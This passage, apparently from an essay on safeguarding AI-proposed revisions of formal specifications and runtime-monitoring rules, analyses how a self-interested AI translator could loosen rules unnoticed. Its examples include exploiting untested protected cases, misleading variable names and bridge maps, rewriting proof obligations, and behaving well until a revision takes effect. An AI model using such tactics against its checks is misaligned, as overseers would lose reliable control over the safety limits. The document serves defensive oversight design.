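People could go further and forbid any change to the most important part of a rule. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) examines this idea for runtime monitoring, in which a program checks a stream of timestamped events against a rule. In a hospital, the rule might require staff to document an intervention within a set time after a low-oxygen alarm, in at least 90 per cent of cases. If staffing or sensors change, the rule may no longer suit the ward. An AI system called the proposer then suggests a revision, and a conventional program called the governor decides whether to adopt it. Lanotte does not assume that the proposer is competent or honest.

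Each rule has a trigger and a response, and the designer divides each into a protected core and an adaptive part. Either part of the trigger is enough to require a response, but a response counts only if it satisfies both of its parts. A revision can replace at most one adaptive part and cannot change the cores. The time window and the required success rate must stay within the designer's limits. Lanotte proves that after any number of such revisions, every protected trigger still requires a response, and every response that counts still satisfies the protected core.

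However, this does not ensure that protected triggers get a response. Suppose 1 per cent of alarms are protected because they are the most urgent. If staff respond in time to 99 per cent of urgent alarms and 99 per cent of ordinary ones, the overall rate is 99 per cent. If they respond in time to every ordinary alarm and no urgent ones, the overall rate is still 99 per cent. A governor that tests only the overall rate will accept the revised rule in both cases. Lanotte calls this *masked core failure*. Candidate B has a similar flaw, since a low pressure in one compartment can mask a dangerous pressure in the other.

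The proposed remedy is to test protected triggers separately. The governor first fixes the proposed revision, then collects only cases that begin afterwards, so the proposer can't choose a rule to fit evidence it has already seen. After q completed cases with an observed success rate p̂, the governor calculates a cautious lower bound on the true average rate:

L = p̂ − √(ln(1/δ_q) / 2q), where δ_q = 6δ / (π²q²)

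If the result is negative, L is zero. δ is the acceptable probability of error. Because the values of δ_q add up to δ over all sample sizes, the governor can check the bound after every case without the probability of error exceeding δ. It calculates one bound for all triggers and another for protected triggers, dividing δ between the two bounds. The revision takes effect only when both bounds reach their required rates.

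The designer also divides a total error budget among successive revisions, for instance by halving the allowance each time. Lanotte proves that the total budget bounds the probability of ever adopting a revision whose true average rate, either overall or on protected triggers, was too low during its test. This holds however the proposer works. The governor tests only one proposal for each version of the rule, because repeated attempts would require dividing the budget further.

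Some alarms will still be waiting for a response when a new rule takes effect. Lanotte judges each alarm by the rule in force when it began, so later revisions can't change the result. In one example, an alarm begins under a rule that allows eight time steps, and staff respond after six. If a later three-step limit applied retroactively, this response would count as late. The same protection would stop a self-interested proposer from extending a deadline just before the system missed it.

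The experiments used simulated data and a small machine-learning model as the proposer. The model learned to predict how far a revision's overall success rate would exceed the threshold, but had no access to the rate for protected triggers. In the first test of masked failure, every response to a protected trigger failed and every other response succeeded. When protected triggers were 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the total, a governor that tested only the overall rate adopted the bad revision in all 200 runs at each level. At 7 per cent, it adopted the revision in 167 of 200 runs. A governor that applied both tests never adopted it.

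The proposer optimised the quantity it could observe, and the failures were in the part it couldn't, without any attempt to deceive. A translator with information about which part the governor didn't test could presumably do at least as much damage.

The double test also rejects some good revisions, at least for a long time. Lanotte set both required rates at 90 per cent and made 20 per cent of the triggers protected. When the true success rate on protected triggers was 92 per cent, none of 100 runs passed within 150,000 time steps. All runs passed at 95 and 99 per cent, after medians of 4,177 and 1,160 protected cases respectively.

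In another simulation, the proposer could revise the rule repeatedly while success on protected triggers fell from 99 to 55 per cent. With only the overall test, 27 of 100 histories included a revision that took effect while the protected rate was below 90 per cent, compared with none when both tests were used. The governor also adopted fewer revisions with both tests, an average of 2.7 per history instead of 4.8.

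The last experiment simulated 30,000 hospital alarms, using invented success rates. The proposer suggested extending the response window from three time steps to eight. Under the new rule, 95.3 per cent of all alarms got a response in time, but only 60.8 per cent of the urgent ones did. The change passed the overall test after 3,321 alarms but never passed the double test. The governor rejected another suggestion immediately because it removed the protected response.

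Strong evidence about rare cases takes a long time to collect. With an error allowance of 1.25 per cent for the protected group, the governor needs 928 protected cases with no failures to establish a 90 per cent success rate. If 1 per cent of alarms are protected, it needs about 92,800 alarms. Nobody could test a rule against burst tanks this way, and a 90 per cent success rate would be far too low a standard for such a rule.

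The evidence also covers only the test period. Lanotte points out that two processes can match in everything observed so far and then diverge. This is a particular problem when the AI system that benefits from the revision controls the events, because it could behave well until the new rule takes effect. The framework also assumes a fixed vocabulary. In a revised world model, the translator might redefine "urgent alarm" without changing the text of the protected core.

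### What the proofs cost

Deciding whether an extension is conservative can be far harder than checking a proof that it is. For first-order logic, no algorithm can decide it in every case. Jung and colleagues proved that the same is true of two restricted versions, the two-variable fragment and the guarded fragment. In both, an algorithm can always determine whether a set of axioms is consistent, so conservativity is the harder question. For the guarded fragment, their proof turns any machine with two counters into two sentences. Adding the second sentence to the first is conservative exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all such machines.

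The table shows how hard it is to decide proof-based conservativity in several languages.

| Language | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| First-order logic | No algorithm |
| Two-variable fragment, or guarded fragment | No algorithm |
| Guarded fragment with only two variables | Doubly exponential time |
| ALC, a standard description logic | Doubly exponential time |
| ELI, a simpler description logic that can reverse relations | Doubly exponential time |
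| EL, a still simpler description logic, with no circular definitions | Polynomial time |

The result for ELI comes from *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020). Doubly exponential time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. For n = 10, that number has 309 digits. The model-based version is harder still, since no algorithm can decide it even for some description logics that have neither "not" nor "or".

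Proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs, largely avoid this problem by encouraging users to add definitions instead of axioms. In *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Gengelbach, Åman Pohjola and Weber (2021) prove that such definitions are conservative in the model-based sense in higher-order logic, a language that many proof assistants use. They checked the proof in one of these assistants, HOL4. A program therefore only has to check that each definition follows certain rules, such as not being circular, instead of deciding afresh whether it is conservative. New axioms generally aren't guaranteed to be conservative.

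Machine-checking was worthwhile even for this basic result. When Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach formalised a related argument, they found that an earlier proof by Gengelbach and Weber relied on mistaken assumptions from previous work.

The theorem has an exception that a translator could exploit. The logic allows overloading, which means one symbol can have different definitions for different types of object. A rule can use the symbol before all of those definitions exist. Gengelbach and colleagues give the example of "less than or equal to" for lists, which depends on the same relation for the items in the lists. Defining the relation for a new type of item also changes what it means for lists of those items. The theorem therefore protects only symbols that do not depend on the new definition. For example, an old rule might forbid any component from being "overfilled" when the theory defines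 that word for tanks but not yet for compartments. A translator that supplies the missing definition decides what the old rule means for compartments. People can prevent this by requiring every term in a specification to have a complete definition before the translator starts work.

No-loosening proofs are often easier. For the tank, a program can check all 441 states, or a solver can look for pressures that satisfy C while their average exceeds 10 bar. The proofs may be much harder for large models with complicated dynamics, but the translator can do the work of finding them. If it cannot find one, the old specification stays in force.

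### What a self-interested translator can still do

Repeated attempts can get a loose specification past a round-trip check, but not past a sound proof checker. If a candidate breaks the no-loosening obligation in even one state, no valid proof exists. The checker will therefore reject a translation that loosens only one clause out of 1,000.

A translator also cannot avoid the obligation by loosening the specification in small steps. If every state accepted after the second revision corresponds to one accepted after the first, and each of those corresponds to one accepted originally, then the final specification is no looser than the original under the combined map. However, small errors in the maps can accumulate. If each revision rounds pressures down by up to half a bar, four revisions could raise the real limit by almost 2 bar.

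These protections require the checking program to generate the proof obligations itself, from a stored copy of the old specification and all its definitions. If the translator writes the statement to be proved, it can prove something easier, as LongCat-Flash-Prover did by editing the material around a theorem. The proof should also cover every state, including those the new model treats as unreachable. Otherwise the translator could write dynamics in which the second compartment never exceeds 10 bar, and C would pass because the model excludes every dangerous state.

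The translator can still influence anything the obligations assume. It can propose a bridge map that makes B look faithful, or a world model with no variable for the second compartment. It can preserve a weakness in the old specification and leave out hazards that the revision has just revealed. None of this requires a false proof, so a better proof checker would not prevent it.

The proofs do make the remaining task smaller. A specification with 1,000 clauses might use only 50 variables, and with a no-loosening proof, reviewers can focus on how the map translates those 50 instead of comparing every clause. For the tank, that means deciding whether p corresponds to the average pressure, the larger pressure or the pressure in the first compartment. The answer depends on how the wall bursts, so it has to come from someone who knows the tank.

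## Combining the checks and changing who benefits

If people accept a translation only when it passes several checks, a loose translation gets through only if every check misses it. This helps less if the checks tend to miss the same translations.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose three checks each miss 10 per cent of loose translations. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same translation with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that a common cause defeats all three in 5 per cent of cases. Each check still misses 10 per cent overall, so it misses about 5.3 per cent of the remaining cases. The probability that all three miss is

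0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

That is about 5 per cent, or 50 times the figure for independent checks. A fourth check with the same weakness would hardly change the 5 per cent, but one that also misses 10 per cent and doesn't share the weakness would reduce it to about 0.5 per cent.

These figures hold only if the translator doesn't deliberately exploit the common cause. A translator that knows about it can exploit it in every translation, and all three checks will then miss every one.

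The bridge map is a likely common cause of failure across the checks. Suppose the translator proposes candidate B, which limits the average pressure to 10 bar, and supplies the averaging map. The no-loosening proof succeeds, and reviewers see an empty list of changed states. If a program uses the map and the old rule to label new scenarios, it labels compartment pressures of 5 and 15 bar acceptable, so the scenario library also agrees with B. All three checks pass because they rely on the same faulty map. An accident report with a separate reading from each compartment would expose B, because the report's label doesn't come from the map.

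Misleading names and explanations can also make several checks fail at once. If the translator calls the average `tank_pressure`, the name may mislead the model that describes the specification, the engineer who approves it and whoever writes the scenarios. A third shared cause of failure is using related language models to translate, describe and judge.

### How often models make the same mistakes

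Measurements suggest that a common failure rate of 5 per cent is realistic for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People disagreed about many items, but differences in difficulty explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

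Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The correlation is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. Here it was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

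Mathematics gives a similar result. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3 per cent. Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails. In the example with three checks, the correlation between any two is about 0.47, but three checks with the same miss rates and correlations could all miss together in anywhere from 0.5 to 5.3 per cent of cases. People therefore need to measure the joint failure rate directly, for instance by running all the checks on deliberately loosened translations.

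Joint failure can be rarer on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of multiple-choice questions. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, and a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If any one check can veto a translation, a single correct check can stop a bad translation that a majority vote would accept, although a single mistaken check can also block a good one.

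Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer.

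In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether models from different families share fewer errors than models from the same family. They compared pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But both models in a cross-family pair accepted the same false claim only slightly less often, at 8.9 per cent of false claims against 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs. With another method, cross-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 against 8.4 per cent.

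The formula for joint error explains why the gain is so small. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each have an error rate of 10 per cent, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Halving one judge's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 2.9 per cent. Choosing a more accurate second judge can therefore reduce shared errors more than choosing one from a different family.

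Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose two judges separately consider the statements "the new specification accepts a state that the old one rejected" and "the new specification accepts no such state". Exactly one is true, so if both judges agree with both statements, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions revealed 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. The rest produced no contradiction because both judges accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

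Models may also favour work that resembles their own. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families choose between two answers, neither of which the judge had written. An answer got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent.

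Hiding the author's name doesn't remove a model's preference for its own work. In the medical evaluation in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it. But not every judge has this preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. People should therefore test a judge on the translator's work before relying on it.

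Combining models can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 judge configurations were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Redundancy also helped in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated a 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of the human programmers. In the original, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers implement the same missile-launch specification. In the new experiment, 48 AI-written programs passed the initial screening.

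On a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. For translations, the shared failures suggest that ambiguous requirements are another cause of errors in common, and that changing the model would not remove it.

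### Arrangements that reduce the gain from looseness

People can also organise the work so that the translator has less to gain from a loose specification. The simplest step is to separate the translator from the system whose actions the specification limits, so that the translator can't use the extra freedom a loose specification allows. The translator also doesn't need to see that system's controller. Wang and colleagues found that models shown a faulty program sometimes copied the fault into its specification.

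A drawback of using a separate translator is that it has to learn the new variables from another source, often the system that introduced them. Separation also achieves little if both systems are copies of the same model, or if developers reward the translator whenever the controller passes verification. It would be better to reward the translator for correctly classifying hidden scenarios that have been labeled independently. These should include acceptable scenarios as well as unacceptable ones, because rewarding strictness alone would encourage specifications that forbid everything.

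**Several translators.** People can ask several translators for specifications and require the system to satisfy every specification. The combined rule is at least as strict as each one, so a single good translation is enough to keep it from being too loose. The table shows some combinations for the divided tank. Specification A sets a 10 bar limit on the larger of the two pressures, B sets it on their average, and C sets it on the pressure in the first compartment.

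| Rule | States accepted | Dangerous states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| B alone, or C alone | 231 | 110 |
| Both B and C | 176 | 55 |
| At least two of A, B and C | 176 | 55 |
| A, B and C | 121 | 0 |
| C and a limit of 10 bar on the second compartment | 121 | 0 |

Requiring both B and C still allows the 55 dangerous states that both rules accept. A majority vote that includes A does no better, because B and C outvote it. But two loose rules can be enough if they accept different dangerous states. C and a limit on the second compartment each accept 110 dangerous states, but requiring both is equivalent to A.

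This arrangement takes more work and accumulates unnecessary restrictions. If three translators each wrongly forbid 5 per cent of safe states, and their mistakes are independent, the combined rule wrongly forbids about 14 per cent.

A more cautious policy is to adopt a new specification only if the translators' versions are equivalent. A solver would find that B and C disagree on 110 states, and people would have to resolve the disagreement before the system could use the new model. The stricter reading, which requires both B and C, would let the plant run sooner but would accept the 55 dangerous states. The equivalence check can still miss an error that both translators make, because two translators that both write B will agree.

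In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make such shared errors less likely. One of their tasks was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications by the same model, eight had the same mistake of always allowing −1, and only five were correct. The mistaken version was the most common, so a vote would have chosen a loose specification.

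Dai and colleagues have a model write each specification twice, in two artificial formal languages that divide the logic into different building blocks, so the model can't reuse the structure of one version in the other. Their method accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the accepted specifications that allowed all the correct outputs rejected 96.2 per cent of faulty programs, compared with 78.3 per cent for the strongest alternative method. The researchers also found that disagreement between the two versions could reveal an ambiguity in the task, which is useful to know before people approve a translation.

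People can keep the old rule in force by requiring the system to satisfy the old specification, evaluated in the old model, as well as the new one. How much this protects the tank depends on how the plant measures the old variable p. If p comes from a gauge in the first compartment, the old rule amounts to C, so the system must satisfy both B and C. If p comes from the translator's averaging map, the old rule amounts to B and adds no protection. People therefore need to preserve the old measurement procedure along with the old formula.

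Keeping both rules means verifying the system twice. It also cancels the benefit of correcting an unnecessarily strict rule, so people need a way to retire the old specification eventually.

A revision that only forbids more could take effect once the translator has supplied a no-loosening proof. A revision that accepts anything new would need independent evidence, such as pressure tests, and approval from people who had not relied on the translator's explanation. This would focus reviewers' limited attention on the more dangerous revisions, but it would also delay honest corrections. Changes to the bridge map need the same scrutiny, since the map determines what counts as new.

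### ProofLoom's signature contracts

Two systems from 2026 already govern revisions that AI agents propose to formal models and specifications. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a system that translates published optimisation algorithms and their proofs into Lean. The system builds a formal model of each algorithm, including its assumptions and the theorem to be proved. Sometimes the proof stalls because the model can't express a step in the published argument. The model then has to change, but a careless change could make the theorem easier to prove by assuming something that the published argument had proved.

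An agent that proposes such a change must write a *signature contract*. The contract lists the affected definitions and statements, cites the supporting passage in the source and identifies the proofs that need checking again. It also says whether each added fact is an assumption in the source or something the source derives. Let D be the derived claims in a contract, P the claims with complete proofs, O the recorded proof obligations and A the new assumptions. The revision must satisfy

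D ⊆ P ∪ O and D ∩ A = ∅

Every derived claim must either have a proof or remain on the list of things to prove, and none may become an assumption. A language model called the Judge compares the revision with the source and rejects unsupported assumptions or weakened theorems. If it approves, a second Judge reviews the revision independently, and the revision goes back if the two disagree.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 43 recorded obstacles. The complete system produced 33 faithful repairs and one incorrect repair, and the rest were incomplete. Without the Judge, it produced 29 faithful repairs and six incorrect ones. In one of the incorrect repairs, the system required every earlier stage of an algorithm to meet a condition that was not in the source. The theorem then covered fewer cases, as a tank rule would if it applied only when the partition was open. The system made fewer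 incorrect repairs with the Judge, as expected, but the numbers are so small that chance could explain the difference.

GPT-5.5 fills every role in the system, so the second Judge may make the same mistakes as the first and as the agent that wrote the revision. The paper acknowledges that repeated model errors can move assumptions or conclusions away from the source. A program detects changes to protected statements, but language models judge whether a changed definition keeps its meaning. If someone redefined "tank pressure" as the average, only a reviewing model could object, and it would have no passage to cite unless the requirement mentioned unequal pressures.

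### Accord's rules for weaker promises

*Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Accord, which verifies libraries written in C. Each function has a contract with a *precondition*, which callers must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which the function guarantees if they do. An agent can make a proof easier by strengthening the precondition or weakening the postcondition.

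Accord's agents first describe the intended behaviour in plain language, and people review this description before the agents write formal contracts. The agents can revise the contracts under set rules while working on the proofs. An agent that adds a precondition must explain why callers should be responsible for it and which intended uses it excludes. A weaker postcondition must still guarantee everything that the approved description and later function calls require. If the program is faulty, the agent must report the fault instead of changing the contract to hide it. People compare the final contracts with the approved description and the recorded revisions.

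A small library for managing lists shows why later calls matter. In an early version, the contract for adding an item guaranteed only that the result was some list, and the proof succeeded. But the function that counts items requires a list short enough for its length to fit in a C integer, and nobody can prove that about an unspecified list. So the proof for a sequence of calls failed until the contract for adding an item guaranteed more.

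The same idea could make part of the verification process depend on a strict tank specification. Suppose a separate proof that the wall will hold requires the pressure in each compartment to be at most 10 bar. A guarantees this, but B and C don't, so the later proof would fail if the translator proposed either of them. This works only if someone other than the translator wrote the wall requirement, since otherwise the translator could weaken both the requirement and the tank specification.

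Accord proved that all 259 functions in seven test cases were memory-safe, meaning free of errors such as reading outside a block of memory. Human review took an estimated 25.65 hours, or about six minutes per function. In a separate case, one contract required callers to choose an algorithm before supplying random data. A reviewer checked the reason for this restriction and found a sequence of calls that made the program read past the end of a buffer. The library's developers have since fixed the fault.

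The agents write the description that people approve, the reasons for each revision and the record that people later inspect, so one misleading explanation could affect both human reviews. Between the reviews, the agents judge whether a weaker postcondition still meets the approved description. Later proofs can catch an omission only if it affects a later proof. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may miss omissions or unjustified restrictions. The evaluation did not include deliberately weakened contracts, so it doesn't show how often reviewers would catch one.

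### When strictness accumulates

A serious objection to these arrangements is that specifications could become so strict that the system is useless. If each revision wrongly forbids 5 per cent of the safe states still allowed, only about 36 per cent of the original safe states will be allowed after 20 revisions. Operators who can't run the plant may switch to manual control, approve exceptions without reading them or turn the checks off. The plant could then be less safe than under a slightly loose specification.

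People can avoid much of this accumulation by translating from the original specification at every revision, so that unnecessary restrictions added by earlier translators don't carry over. They can also require each new specification to permit certain essential operations. Accord does something similar by proving that at least one sequence of calls uses all of a library's functions that are available to outside programs, which rules out a specification so strict that nobody can use it.

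For the tank, engineers might require that operators be able to fill either compartment to 8 bar while the other is empty. A passes this test, but a rule that allows only equal pressures fails it. People who know the plant should choose these operations, because a self-interested translator could pick operations that only a loose specification permits. If no specification can both allow an essential operation and keep the wall safe, the conflict is in the requirement, and people have to resolve it openly.

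Even if tests show that the wall can withstand 12 bar, operators will still have to wait for people to approve a higher limit. Managers can shorten the wait by recording which restrictions most often block operations that engineers consider safe, and reviewing those restrictions first. They can also limit the number of revisions to what reviewers can handle. This will delay some useful improvements, but operators will have less reason to bypass the checks.
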